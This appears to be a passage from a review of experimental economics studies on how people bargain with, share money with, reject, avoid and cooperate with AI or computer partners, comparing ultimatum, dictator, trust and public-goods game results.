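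The belief was also much weaker in the game than outside it. In a separate survey of 101 people, the researchers subtracted each decision-maker's rating for reason from its rating for feeling. The average scores for an AI and a person were 7.5 points apart. After the game, with slightly different questions, the gap was less than 3 points. An offer of 10 cents may have made both kinds of proposer look calculating.

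Even if the belief does matter, it's not obvious why it should make people accept low offers. A responder who accepts earns the same 10 cents whether the proposer chose the offer by reason or by feeling, and a proposer who coolly worked out how little to offer might seem worse than one who was careless. People may copy the style of whoever they are dealing with, so that an opponent who calculates prompts them to calculate too. Or they may not take a low offer from an AI as an insult.

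The researchers admit that their data can't rule out that people hold an AI less responsible for its actions or don't expect it to follow fairness norms. To distinguish these explanations from the effect of a perceived style of thinking, they suggest pairing participants with a human described as highly intelligent or as lacking emotion. If responders were as lenient with that person as with an AI, the perceived style of thinking would be the likely cause. If they punished the person as usual, the likely cause would be something about the AI itself.

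### Experiments that found no difference, or the opposite

In the 2023 training experiments, where every participant faced both kinds of proposer, Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference in how participants responded to offers from an AI and from people. In Experiment 1, one analysis fell just short of significance (p = 0.051) and the other gave p = 0.18. In Experiment 2, the two analyses gave p = 0.52 and p = 0.91, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction.

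In Experiment 1, the estimated change in the odds of accepting was between 12 and 25 percent, depending on how the researchers coded the type of partner. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, the odds of accepting were about 60 percent higher for an AI. The training experiments were probably large enough to detect a difference of that size.

These tests pool people who were training an AI with people who were not. If trainers were harsher on the AI and controls more lenient, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers allowed for this pattern in their models but report no sign of it.

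Treiman and colleagues suspect that their human proposers didn't seem human enough. Participants saw only an anonymous outline, which may not have provoked the usual anger, whereas an actor sat across from the participant in one earlier experiment. The contrast with Sanfey's experiment, where participants had met their partners and saw their photographs, supports this explanation. Their other suggestion, that people respond less to the type of partner when they play online, is weaker because participants in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* also played online and still treated the AI differently.

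The number of rounds may also matter. Participants in the training experiments made 24 decisions in a few minutes, with AI and human proposers mixed together. Many probably settled on a minimum offer and applied it to everyone. Someone who makes only one decision has no such rule, so a mention of AI may influence that decision more.

In *The Ultimatum Game as Measurement Tool for Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Interaction* (Torta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013), 138 people played online against a person, a humanoid robot or a computer. Contrary to the usual result, they rejected the computer's offers more often than the person's or the robot's. They also took longer to answer the computer than the robot.

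According to Treiman and colleagues, Torta's team thought their experiment may not have emphasized enough whether the partner was a person, a robot or a computer. That could explain why the usual leniency towards computers was missing, but not why people rejected the computer's offers more often. People treated the robot and the person similarly, which suggests that a humanlike body matters more than whether the partner is a machine. Torta and colleagues call their work exploratory, so this result needs replication before it can outweigh the others.

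*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises a repeated ultimatum game that Borthakur and colleagues published in 2025. Participants were more likely to reject an AI's offer than a person's when it gave them less than the other player, and less likely to when it gave them more.

People acted as if they had a higher α and a lower β in the Fehr-Schmidt formula towards the AI than towards people, meaning that they minded being behind it more and being ahead of it less. Repetition could also explain the extra rejections, because a player who expects more rounds can refuse a low offer in the hope of a better one. If participants thought the AI would adapt more readily than a person, they had more reason to refuse its low offers, and may have been training it without being told to.

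The other experiment, by Ozkes and colleagues in 2024, used a one-shot ultimatum game. Participants did not treat human and algorithmic opponents very differently overall. According to Fu and colleagues, however, they were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when a human beneficiary received the algorithm's earnings. Participants could forgo money either by offering more as proposers or by rejecting offers as responders, so this summary doesn't show whether a beneficiary made rejection more or less common.

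### Three-stage bargaining with a GPT agent

Fu and colleagues directly tested whether responders act differently when a person could receive the AI's earnings, though a refusal means something different in their game. In a laboratory at the University of Osaka, 78 participants bargained over 100 points in each of ten rounds. A third of them bargained with each other. The rest were split into two groups and bargained with an agent running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told one group that the AI's points would not count towards anyone's pay. In the other group, the AI's earnings could go to a participant.

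Player 1 makes an opening offer. If player 2 refuses it, she makes a counter-offer, and if player 1 refuses that, he makes a last offer. Only the third stage is an ultimatum game, because only a refusal of the last offer leaves both players with nothing. But the points lose value at each new stage. Player 1's points are worth 0.6 of their original value in the second stage and 0.36 in the third, and player 2's are worth 0.4 and 0.16.

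Working backward from the third stage shows what selfish players would do. In that stage, player 1 would keep all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to him. To get him to accept an offer in the second stage, player 2 would have to give him 60 points, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. She would keep the other 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to her. She would therefore accept any opening offer of at least 16.

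The AI was much more generous than that. As player 1, it offered 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds when it earned for nobody, and in 125 of 130 when a participant might benefit. A player cannot gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 in the second stage. In the group where the AI earned for nobody, players who refused claimed an average of about 81 points for themselves, which would have been worth 32 if the AI had agreed.

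Participants who refused thus gave up about 8 points even if the AI accepted their counter-offer. Those points were worth 310 yen if the researchers drew the round for payment, or 31 yen in expectation. The AI's payoff would have fallen from 60 points to about 12, a loss of roughly six points for each point the participant gave up. That is about four times the rate when someone refuses a $4 offer in a $10 ultimatum game. Refusing an opening offer was therefore a cheap way to punish the AI, though riskier than it looks, because the AI could refuse the counter-offer.

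Fu and colleagues counted every offer below 50 points as unfair. Participants accepted 85.3 percent of unfair opening offers from people and 86.0 percent from an AI whose earnings went to nobody (p = 1.000). When the AI's earnings could go to a participant, acceptance rose to 97.6 percent (p < 0.001).

The similar rates for people and the AI are weak evidence about very unfair offers, because nearly all of the AI's offers were 40 percent of the total, which responders usually accept from anyone. The experiment could not have shown whether people are more lenient towards machines when the offer is 10 or 20 percent.

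The effect of the beneficiary is easier to see, because refusals fell from 18 out of 129 to 3 out of 126. But these decisions came from only 26 people in each group, who each responded to about five opening offers. Four people who refused nearly every time could account for all 18 refusals. The test that gives p < 0.001 treats every decision as independent, so the evidence for the effect is weaker than that figure implies.

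Fu and colleagues also report that all 18 of people's refusals of the AI were costly, meaning the counter-offer would have left the refuser worse off than accepting. With human proposers, this was true of only 11 of 15 refusals (p = 0.033). This difference does not show that people pay more readily to punish an AI, because it follows almost automatically from the AI's usual offer of 40. After that offer, any counter-offer that leaves the AI something is costly. Some human proposers offered less, so it was possible to gain by refusing them.

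Few rounds reached the third stage, where refusal works as it does in the ultimatum game. When people played each other, 14 of 130 rounds reached it, and 11 of those ended with nothing for either side. When people played the AI that earned for nobody, 14 of 260 rounds reached it, and 5 of those ended with nothing for either side. The AI was sometimes the one responding, so the two sets of rounds aren't cleanly comparable.

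### Rejecting a machine that earns for nobody

If nobody receives the AI's points, a responder has no one to envy, and the Fehr-Schmidt formula reduces to her own payoff. Under this formula, a responder in Fu's game does best to take 40 points rather than an expected 32 at most, however much she dislikes getting less than others (α). Participants in this condition still refused 14 percent of the unfair offers.

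Participants may have counted the AI's points as income despite knowing that nobody would receive them. In that case, accepting 40 is worth 40 − 20α, because the AI would be 20 points ahead. Refusing and getting the average counter-offer would give the participant 32.2 and the AI 11.6, which is worth 32.2 − 0.331 × 20.6, or about 25.4, at the mean β of 0.331 from published estimates. Someone who compares herself with the AI as she would with a person should therefore refuse if her α is above about 0.73. Some people do have an α that high, so the formula can explain the refusals, but only by assuming that participants envied the AI's score.

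A responder might also give only partial weight to the gap between her payoff and the machine's. If she gives it half weight, she acts as if her α were half as large. In a $10 ultimatum game, she would reject $1 from a person if her α was above 0.125, but from a machine only if it was above 0.25. This could produce the usual pattern, in which people reject unfair offers from machines less often but still reject some, though it doesn't explain why anyone would give the gap any weight when the proposer is a machine.

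A random draw has no intentions, so anger at an unkind intention poorly explains why people reject an unfair offer drawn at random. They could still be angry with whoever programmed the computer, or treat it as a social being out of habit. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* suggests that some participants rigidly apply fairness norms to an AI because they see it as somewhat human.

The expressive motive, a wish not to go along with an unfair split, is a more promising explanation. People who refuse unfair offers in the private impunity game, where a refusal punishes nobody, would have the same reason to refuse one from a machine, whether or not anyone gets the rest of the money. This motive would also fit the training experiments, in which people rejected unfair offers more often even when they would never face the AI themselves.

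Fu's participants also had a simpler reason to refuse an offer, since they could ask for more. All of them had passed a quiz on the rules, but some may have underestimated how much they would lose by delaying. Someone who refuses 40 points in the hope of getting 80 is bargaining badly, not enforcing a norm. The one-shot game in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* rules out this explanation because a refusal ended the game. However, the researchers told participants that each player would earn its share, but not what an AI would do with 90 cents. Some may have assumed that the money would go to a company or the AI's developers.

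### Rejecting a machine that earns for a person

Naming a human beneficiary gives the responder somebody to envy. If she compares her 40 points with the beneficiary's 60, the formula predicts that she will reject offers about as often as if a person had made them. Theories of intention predict fewer rejections, because the beneficiary did not propose the split and can't change it, so refusing it would punish someone who has done nothing wrong.

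The results of Fu and colleagues support the view that people reject unfair offers because of the intentions behind them. Participants accepted 97.6 percent of unfair offers from an AI when a person might benefit, more than they accepted from the AI alone or from people. The presence of a human beneficiary seems to have made participants less likely to refuse the AI's offers. Money that goes to a person apparently leads to refusals only when that person is responsible for the offer.

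The payment rule strengthens this interpretation. In the beneficiary group, a participant had only a 50 percent chance of being paid from her own earnings. Otherwise, the researchers paid her what an AI in the same role had earned against another participant. Refusing an offer therefore cost her half as much on average, which should have made refusals more common.

It is also weakened because the researchers, to avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected, did not tell participants outright that the AI's points could affect someone else's pay. They said only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants had to work out that the same rule applied to others.

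Some participants may instead have thought that they could receive the earnings of the AI they were facing. Accepting 40 points would then be worth 50 on average, since they would get either their own 40 or the AI's 60, and they would have a purely selfish reason to accept almost any offer. Asking participants who they thought would receive the AI's points would show how common this misunderstanding was.

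Who benefits from the offer probably matters too. In Osaka, it was another participant, usually a fellow student. Fu and colleagues note that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate with its suppliers. A supplier who refuses a poor offer from one of these chatbots hurts a large company that chose to use it. Suppliers may not want to protect the company, since it both benefits from the offer and is the source of the intention behind it.

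### Where the studies differ

The table compares the machine's refusals with those of human proposers making similar offers. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Study | Source of the machine's offers | Stakes | Who gets the machine's share | How often people reject the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blount | Random draw by a computer | – | The other player | Less often |
| Sanfey and colleagues | A computer, method unspecified | $10 a round | Unspecified | Less often: about 17% against 49% at $2, and 34% against 60% at $1 |
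| Van 't Wout and colleagues | Generated by a computer | – | – | Less often, according to Treiman and colleagues |
| Dunn and colleagues | Random draw by a computer | £10 a round, one round in 20 paid | Unspecified | Less often (p = 0.04) |
| Torta and colleagues | A computer or a humanoid robot | – | – | More often for the computer |
| Treiman and colleagues | An AI, method unspecified | 5% of earnings from one $10 round in 24 | Unspecified | No clear difference |
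| Ozkes and colleagues | An algorithm | – | Varied: a person in some cases | Little difference overall |
| Borthakur and colleagues | An AI, over repeated rounds | – | – | More often if the offer favours the AI, less often if it favours the participant |
| *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* | An AI, method unspecified | $1, a single round | The AI, nominally | Less often: 50.8% against 62.5% |
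| Fu and colleagues, no beneficiary | GPT-5.4 | 4,000 yen a round, one round in ten paid | Nobody | No clear difference: 14.0% against 14.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, with beneficiary | GPT-5.4 | The same, with a 50% chance that an AI's earnings replace the participant's own | Possibly another participant | Less often: 2.4% against 14.7% |

Whether the machine's offer is drawn at random explains part of the pattern. In both experiments that clearly used a random draw, participants rejected unfair offers from the machine less often than those from people, as one would expect if people punish intentions. But leniency doesn't require a random draw, because participants in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* were also more lenient towards an AI that had supposedly made its own offer.

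The size of the offers explains at least one of the null results. Sanfey's experiment and *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* found clear differences for offers of 10 or 20 percent of the total, which some people accept and others reject. Fu's AI offered 40 percent, and acceptance was already too high to rise much.

Half of the offers in Treiman and colleagues' study were between $1 and $3, so their null result needs another explanation. The best candidate is the anonymous outline that represented the human proposer. Sanfey's participants could picture the person offering them $1, and that experiment found the largest gap between rejections of human and machine offers. People may show a faceless human proposer some of the leniency they show a computer.

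Repeated play is a plausible reason for Borthakur's result, since people may refuse an offer to try to get a better one. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sanfey's participants played ten rounds with the same computer and still rejected its offers less often than offers from people. But they had no particular reason to think the computer would respond to refusals.

The size of the stakes does not explain the differences between the studies' results well. Participants were more lenient towards the machine both when a guaranteed 10 cents was at stake and when they had a one-in-20 chance of receiving a few pounds, while the studies with null results used both tiny and fairly large payments. None of these experiments gradually raised the cost of rejecting a machine's offer while keeping everything else the same, so they show that some people will pay a little to reject one, but not how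 quickly they would stop as the cost rose.

None of these studies independently varied how the offer was set and who received the rest of the money. Researchers could vary both in a single round with an offer of $2 out of $10. Either a random draw or an AI's own choice would set the offer, and the remaining $8 would go either to nobody or to a named person. If people reject the AI's choice more often than the random draw even when nobody gets the $8, they are punishing the AI for what it chose. If they reject both equally often, they are objecting to the split.

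## Sharing money with machines and with people

Gifts are better evidence than refused offers of whether people care what a machine earns. A responder who refuses a machine's offer may be angry, bargaining for more or acting on principle. Someone who gives up money to raise a machine's payoff, and expects nothing back, must think that the payoff matters. People make such gifts to machines much less often than to each other, and how often they do so depends mainly on whether a person ends up with the money.

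### Who gets the machine's money

Most researchers studying cooperation with machines have not told participants what happens to the machine's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 such experiments and found no information about this in 132. In 14, participants read that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did. Only nine named a human beneficiary, who was an uninvolved person in seven and the algorithm's programmer in two.

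Von Schenk and colleagues then compared all five descriptions with a human partner. Each of 899 Americans played one of two games for 30 rounds, and the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen round. The first game was a two-option dictator game much like the one Klockmann and colleagues used to train an algorithm.

The second, a reciprocity game, adds an earlier move by the partner, who can either settle for a third split or let the participant choose between the usual two. If the third split gives the partner 800 points and the participant 200, and both other splits give the partner less and the participant more, letting the participant choose is kind. In other rounds, the third split was the worst for the partner and the best for the participant, so letting the participant choose was unkind. Machine partners copied the moves of human ones.

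The table combines the two games. The weight is the same w as in Klockmann and colleagues' training experiments. A w of zero means that a participant ignores her partner's money.

| Partner, and who gets its money | Generous choices | Weight on the partner's money when the participant is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A person, who keeps it | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| A machine; another participant gets it | 24.3% | 0.24 |
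| A machine; its programmer gets it | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| A machine; no information | 14.5% | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| A machine; the machine earns it | 13.4% | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| A machine; nobody gets it | 9.4% | −0.01 to 0.05 |

When "the machine earned" the money, the researchers simply didn't pay it out, so the last two groups were told the same thing in different words. Describing the machine as an earner raised generous choices by only 4 percentage points. Naming a human beneficiary raised them by 10 to 15 points over the same baseline of "nobody gets it" or the machine. Whether that person was the programmer or a stranger made no significant difference. In the dictator game alone, people were almost twice as willing to share when told a stranger would receive the money as when given no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a short summary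 of the study.

Even the few gifts to machines without a beneficiary may not reflect concern for the machine. People chose the generous option only 3 to 5 percent of the time in rounds where it gave the machine more without raising the total. Most of the remaining generosity must have come from rounds where giving raised the total, and some people may have given simply because they dislike wasting points.

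The article's percentages are a better guide than its effect sizes. It reports a Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual values, of 0.070 between a human partner and a machine that earns for a stranger. That difference is 5.6 percentage points, so the standard deviation would have to be 80 points, but a percentage that runs from 0 to 100 can't have a standard deviation much above 50. The article also reports a d above 1 for the difference between a human partner and each of the three machines without a named beneficiary. If each choice is treated as a separate yes-or-no decision, d is about 0.13 and 0.15 for the two machines with a beneficiary, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the other three.

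### What a pound for the partner is worth

These weights imply that a participant who was ahead of another person would give up about 53 pence to raise that person's pay by £1. The figure fell to about 31 pence when the partner was a machine whose earnings went to somebody. It was at most 5 pence when the machine's earnings went to nobody or the participant didn't know who received them.

When participants were behind, they put almost no weight on the partner's money, whether the partner was a person (an estimated weight of −0.07) or one of the machines (between −0.12 and 0.04). Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind a machine as much as being behind a person. The comparison holds, but estimates this close to zero look more like indifference than envy. Even at −0.12, a participant would pay only about 11 pence to take £1 away from a machine.

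Envy could explain why some people refused 40 points out of 100 from an AI whose earnings went to nobody, but only if their Fehr-Schmidt α were much higher than the average here, which was no more than 0.12. However, a dictator hasn't received an insulting offer, which might make people dislike getting less than the other player more strongly.

Von Schenk and colleagues also report that reciprocity disappears when no human earns the machine's money, but reciprocity was weak even toward human partners. The weight people put on a human partner's money rose by 0.13 after a kind move and by 0.10 after an unkind one, a difference of only 0.03. People seem to have been a little more generous in this game whatever the partner did.

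A further analysis sorted participants into three types, including one labeled "spiteful". This type made up 11 percent of participants with a human partner. With a machine partner, it made up 41 percent when the machine earned the money and 55 percent when nobody did. Despite the label, few participants gave up money to lower a machine's payoff. When interests conflict in a two-option game, the option that pays the participant more also pays her partner less, so the statistical model may not reliably separate spiteful people from those who just take the money.

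### Convenient guesses

People who were told nothing about what happened to the machine's money behaved almost exactly like those who were told that the machine kept it. When asked afterwards, 42 percent of the first group said they believed that nobody received the money. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18 percent of them believed this. These onlookers were also more likely to think that the experimenter kept the money (21 percent, compared with 4 percent of players).

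Von Schenk and colleagues infer that players believed what suited them, since they need not feel guilty about keeping money that no one else would have received. But the players answered after making their choices, so they may have been justifying selfish decisions. Either way, the finding makes it harder to interpret the ultimatum experiments that did not explain what happened to the machine's share. Some responders in those experiments probably decided that the computer's $8 went to no one, which gave them less reason to mind the split.

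### Gifts to robots

Players in another set of dictator games seem to have been surprisingly generous to machines. In *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026) showed students in India and the Netherlands pictures of 18 commercial robots and asked how much of €10 or ₹250 they would give to each. The students gave away 48 percent when the money was imaginary and 35 percent when it was real, with one decision in 18 paid out.

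That is more than the 28 percent that human recipients get on average in Engel's meta-study, and it seems unlikely that students care more about a robot than about another person. The question "how much would you give?" implies that one gives something. In the last experiment, also with real money, the researchers first asked whether the student wanted to give the robot any money. The average gift fell to 18 percent, and students agreed to give in only 39 percent of cases. When they agreed, they must have given about 46 percent of the sum on average, so the extra question reduced the number of gifts rather than their size.

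Dev and colleagues accept that the earlier versions of their experiments may have prompted people to give. None of the experiments had human recipients, so they can't show how much less a robot gets than a person would in the same set-up. The students also rated each robot's character just before deciding about the money, which may have encouraged them to treat it as a person. They gave more to robots they found likeable, and likeability predicted gifts better than resemblance to a human did. Some people may therefore give a robot money to show that they like it, without considering how it would use the money.

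### When ChatGPT decides for a person

AI agents outside the laboratory usually act for someone. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recreated this situation with 2,905 people in five two-player games. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of participants, who still received the payoffs. In the groups where the AI's use was disclosed, the other player made two decisions, one to apply if the person chose and one to apply if ChatGPT did.

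In the trust game, a sender can give 2 of her 5 units of money to a receiver. The 2 units are tripled to 6, and the receiver decides how many to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, a player earns the most by cooperating if the other player also cooperates, but otherwise earns less by cooperating than by defecting. In the coordination game, players earn more if they name the same planet.

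| Decision | The other person decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Trust game: senders who pass money on | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players who cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: players who cooperate | 76% | 70% |
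| Coordination game: players who name the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

The amount returned in the trust game is the closest thing here to a pure gift. The receiver already has the sender's money and gains nothing by returning any of it, and whatever she returns goes to a person. Participants returned about 8 percent less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. Von Schenk and colleagues found that participants made about a fifth fewer generous choices when a machine stood between them and a human beneficiary. People are evidently somewhat less generous to a person when an AI is the intermediary, but the reduction is far smaller than when a machine has no human beneficiary.

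The other decisions depend on both concern for the partner and guesses about what ChatGPT will do. A proposer may offer ChatGPT less because she expects it to accept less, which may also be why people offered less to the AI in Fu, Hanaki and Wang's bargaining experiment. With the stag hunt payoffs that Dvorak and colleagues used, a selfish player should cooperate only if she thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Participants rated the AI as somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than people.

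They were wrong about that in several of the games. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and it made higher ultimatum offers than people did and accepted lower ones. Petrova's (2026) news report on the study, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes worse outcomes for everyone, but average payoffs in these three games went up once Dvorak and colleagues counted ChatGPT's own moves. The losses appear when people's wary choices are matched with other people's choices. Calculated that way, the loss in the stag hunt was 7.4 percent in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024).

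Responders demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, a difference of 0.05 units out of 10 (p = 0.027). Dvorak and colleagues cite this as evidence that people will uphold fairness at a personal cost. However, people were willing to turn down offers below about 4 from either kind of proposer, and the AI's involvement added almost nothing to that willingness.

When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision, they treated their partner as they would a person, although they expected others to use ChatGPT often. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own personality didn't change how others responded to it.

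### The machine penalty

People cooperate less with partners they know are machines, a drop that economists and psychologists call the machine penalty. It is hard to measure because machines also tend to play differently from people, so participants may be reacting to how their partners play rather than to the fact that they are machines. To avoid this problem, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had all of their nearly 2,000 participants play in groups of four people, but falsely told each player in some groups that the other three were machines.

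In each of 20 rounds, players decided how many tokens to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token cost its contributor 0.6 and gave the other three players 0.4 each. People contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round when they thought all the others were machines. When they thought only one or two were machines, they contributed as much as in an all-human group. That comparison was exploratory, but it fits the results of von Schenk and colleagues, since at least one other person still gained from every token.

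The penalty remained when players could pay only to reward each other or only to punish each other. It disappeared when they could do both, although the margin of error allows a gap of up to 2.3 tokens. Makovi and colleagues had not predicted this result. With rewards alone, players used 73 percent of their chances to reward supposed humans and 47 percent of their chances with supposed machines. A reward may also benefit the player who pays for it, by bringing larger contributions in the next round. Punishment was rare, at about 2 percent of opportunities with supposed humans and 4 percent with supposed machines.

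### Why people cooperated with a fair agent and exploited a kind one

A machine can also remove the penalty by acting fairly, but just being helpful isn't enough. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had Chinese students play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, students exchanged messages with a new partner before playing. The partners were either people or agents running on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The researchers instructed each agent to be cooperative (help its partner), selfish (look after its own score) or fair (balance its own interest with the common one, with slightly more weight on its own).

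The students cooperated about as often with openly labelled fair agents as with people (p = 0.3). They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and about one standard deviation less with selfish agents. The cooperative agents kept every promise. Fair agents mostly cooperated too, but occasionally broke an agreement, usually to avoid being exploited or ending up behind.

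Wang and colleagues suggest that students treated the cooperative agents worse than the fair ones, even though the cooperative agents never let them down, because people cooperate conditionally. On this account, people cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate but also ready to stop, and the fair agents came closest to this pattern. The students' beliefs about each other fit this explanation. Those who played fair agents expected most other students to cooperate with those agents, while those who played cooperative agents were split on whether others would cooperate in return or exploit the agents. A student who thinks everyone else is exploiting a machine has little reason to hold back, especially if nobody seems to be harmed.

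Fear of retaliation can't explain the behavior of students who understood the rules, because every round brought a new partner and defecting always paid more, whether the agent was fair or cooperative. The fair agents must have changed what the students thought was appropriate, or how seriously they took their partner.

The direct evidence for a benefit from broken promises is weak. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve showing human cooperation rising and then falling as agents break more promises. But the curve combines all three kinds of agent. Since the cooperative agents never broke promises and the selfish ones often did, the curve largely reflects the agents' different instructions. Fair agents also reached more agreements with the students before play, so their messages may have encouraged cooperation. The researchers say that their findings about causes are only correlations.

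They repeated the experiment without revealing whether partners were people or machines, and the main results were the same. So the students' poor treatment of the cooperative agents doesn't seem to depend on the machine label. People may treat any unconditionally generous stranger this way when they lose nothing by exploiting her. Makovi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using only human players.

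### Paying for fairness without caring about the machine

Weak concern for a machine's payoff can be consistent with the training experiments, where people gave up money to influence how a machine behaves. A trainer who rejects an offer of $3 out of $10 gives up her $3 and destroys the $7 the machine would have kept. Her choice makes sense if she cares about the people who will receive the machine's offers, or about fair splits themselves.

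The Fehr-Schmidt formula can show how much such a motive has to be worth. Let k be the weight that she gives to a gap between herself and a machine, from 0 (the machine's money doesn't count) to 1 (it counts like a person's), and let V be what it is worth to her to teach the AI one lesson in fairness. She rejects an offer of x dollars out of $10 when

V > x − kα(10 − 2x)

With α = 0.5 and an offer of $3, accepting is worth only $1 to her if the machine's money counts like a person's, so she will reject only if the lesson is worth more than $1 to her. If the machine's money doesn't count at all, accepting is worth the full $3, and the lesson must be worth more than that. She then has no envy to give her a reason to reject, so the wish to teach must justify the whole cost. In the 2023 experiments, that cost was less than a cent per rejection.

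Generosity towards machines and rejection of unfair offers also respond differently when other people are removed from the situation. Generous choices towards a machine fell by roughly half when no human benefited from them. But in the training variant that TRIADS describes, where nobody in the study would meet the AI afterwards, participants rejected unfair offers about as often as before. If they were rejecting offers during training out of generosity towards the people behind the AI or those who would later meet it, rejections should have fallen too.

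In a more direct test, the same people would first divide money with a machine whose share goes to nobody, and then play the responder, with some of them training the machine. If training increased rejections as much among those who gave the machine nothing as among those who gave it something, concern for the machine's payoff would not contribute to people's willingness to pay to make it fair.

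## Paying to avoid or punish a machine

Without waiting for a machine to make a bad offer, people can give up money to bargain with a person instead, and some games let them pay to have money taken from a partner. Avoiding a machine does not make it fairer, and a fine can do so only if the machine learns from fines or its owner reacts to them.

### Choosing a human opponent

In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) ran an ultimatum game experiment with 480 participants. Responders chose whether to face a person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a passive human proposer. Most chose a human opponent. Responders also demanded more money to accept a deal with the autonomous AI.

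Preferring a person could be self-interest, if people expect better offers from one. To check this, the researchers asked participants what they expected their opponents to do and paid them for accurate answers. The majority of responders who expected to earn the most from a person chose accordingly, but those who expected to earn the most from the AI still overwhelmingly avoided it.

Avoiding the AI costs a responder the difference between what she expects to receive from it and what she expects from a person. If she expects $4.50 from the AI and $4 from a person, she gives up 50 cents by choosing the person, so avoiding the AI is worth at least 50 cents to her. This price depends on her guesses about what each would offer, but a researcher could set it directly by adding a bonus for facing the AI and raising the bonus until people switch.

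These responders can't have been trying to make the AI fair, because when they chose, it had not yet made them an offer that they could punish as unfair. Someone who wanted to correct the AI would have to play against it and reject its low offers, as the trainers in Treiman and colleagues' experiments did. A responder usually earns more from an opponent who makes higher offers, so people who avoided the AI while expecting more money from it were probably turning down the fairer partner.

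Their reasons need not have been hostile, though, because a best guess doesn't show how sure someone is of it. A responder who thinks the AI is equally likely to offer $1 or $8 expects $4.50 on average, but may sensibly prefer a person who will almost certainly offer $4. Similarly, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) concluded that people avoided a personalised AI that might leak their data because the risk of a leak was ambiguous, and not only because they valued privacy. The threat of a leak did not affect how participants later bargained with algorithms, so what makes people avoid an AI may not make them bargain harder with one.

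The higher demands are harder to explain, because many ultimatum experiments found people more lenient towards machines. Erlei's responders could choose a human opponent instead, so a deal with the AI may have seemed second best and they may have wanted a larger offer to accept it. The demands could also help explain why responders avoided the AI. If a responder demands at least $5 from the AI and it offers $4.50, she refuses and earns nothing, so she does better by choosing a person whose offer of $4 she would accept.

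People may also expect bargaining with an AI to be unpleasant. Fu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sondern and colleagues in which participants imagined negotiating over a job. They expected less trust and a less satisfying negotiation with an AI than with a person, even when the AI had an avatar.

This aversion depends on the machine's role. In a laboratory experiment on redistributing money, Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, found that more than 60 percent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker. An algorithm that redistributes money is more like a referee than an opponent, and people want a referee to be unbiased. People seem to object more to an AI that bargains against them than to one that decides between them and others.

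### Leaving the machine out of a deal

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) gave three-player groups 12 points to divide in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle the division, so they could avoid the third by making a deal without him. All 2,234 participants were people, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI on the other players' screens, and nobody knew their own label.

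When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, 62.9 percent of their two-player deals were with the opponent labelled human, compared with the 50 percent expected if labels made no difference. By a rough calculation, about 46 percent of the two-player deals in these groups excluded the player labelled AI, compared with a third if everyone had paired up at random.

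Players labelled AI who faced the same mix of opponents made only 52.8 percent of their two-player deals with the human. Their first proposals also offered the human more (3.2 points, against 2.6 for the AI), so the lower percentage doesn't show that they were more tolerant of AI. The difference may come from the third player's options. In a group with two humans, each sees the other as the only human available, so they easily pair up. In a group with one human, the other two players may both want a deal with her, but she can make a two-player deal with only one of them.

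These players gave up few points, if any, by avoiding the AI. In two-player deals, they kept an average of 5.26 points with a human partner and 5.37 with a supposed AI. After adjustment, the gap was 0.18 points out of 12, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true loss could be zero and is unlikely to exceed 0.4 points. The comparison covers only deals that players actually made, and a player who preferred the human might have got different terms from the AI.

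The supposed AIs lost much more than that, earning 18 percent less per round than players labelled human in the same groups. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 percent of the gap to smaller payoffs in deals that included the supposed AIs and 29 percent to their being left out of deals. A player who offers an AI 2.4 points where she would offer a person 3.3 asks for the difference herself or gives it to someone else, so she is not paying to punish the AI. Most of the loss is therefore evidence that people treat machines less generously, but it does not measure what they would pay to hurt or avoid one.

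### Describing the AI differently

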